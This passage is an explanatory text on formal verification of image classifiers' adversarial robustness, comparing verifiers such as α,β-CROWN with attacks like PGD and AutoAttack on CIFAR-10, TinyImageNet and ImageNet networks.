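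The benchmark's designers ran a much stronger attack, PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, on two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. They used CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 1/255, and discarded every image that the attack broke, along with those that were easy to verify. No verifier found an adversarial example for any of the 200 images they kept. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them robust, so for at least those images the attack failed because no adversarial example existed. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but it gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition.

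A verified accuracy can be wrong if the program that produced it makes errors. α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect or unsupported answer among more than 3,000 cases, while the verifier in fourth place gave 94. Most verifiers don't yet produce proofs that a separate program could check. Ladner and colleagues call such proofs a long-term goal.

### Larger networks and ImageNet

For convolutional networks with a few million parameters, verifiers can now determine whether most CIFAR-10 test images have an adversarial example within a given radius, provided that the training or the radius keeps the proofs manageable. The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. Tjeng and colleagues needed 15 seconds per image to verify the residual network with 107,496 ReLUs, but 312 seconds for the MNIST network with 500. More than half of the smaller network's ReLUs were unstable,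 compared with fewer than 2% of the larger one's, and the verifier could not rule out any of the smaller network's wrong classes in advance.

In 2021, Wang and colleagues described verifiers like theirs as limited to models "far from the ImageNet scale". The 2026 competition included an ImageNet network, VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties tested on it. But some of those properties let only one pixel change, and 18 selected cases can't establish accuracy over a test set. The verifiers also found no adversarial examples, so the result doesn't show what an attack would miss. TinyImageNet, with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, is closer to ImageNet's scale than CIFAR-10 is. At 1/255, CNN-7 had 27.81% verified accuracy on TinyImageNet, with 2.36% of the images undecided.

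The networks with tight brackets differ greatly from those on the leaderboard. At 8/255, the true robust accuracy of CNN-7 is at most 36.83%, while the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench keeps 73.71% under AutoAttack. Certified training also tends to leave few unstable ReLUs, so the logits are close to linear within the allowed range. Near-linear logits bring the multi-targeted attack closest to its guarantee. Attacks might therefore miss more adversarial examples on leaderboard models, which were not trained to be easy to verify. However, AutoAttack is much stronger than PGD with a single starting point, which would make the gap between its result and the true robust accuracy smaller.

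An evaluator therefore cannot correct a leaderboard score by subtracting the gaps of one or two points that Tjeng and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. For models of that size, an attack frontier is the nearest substitute for the exact answer.
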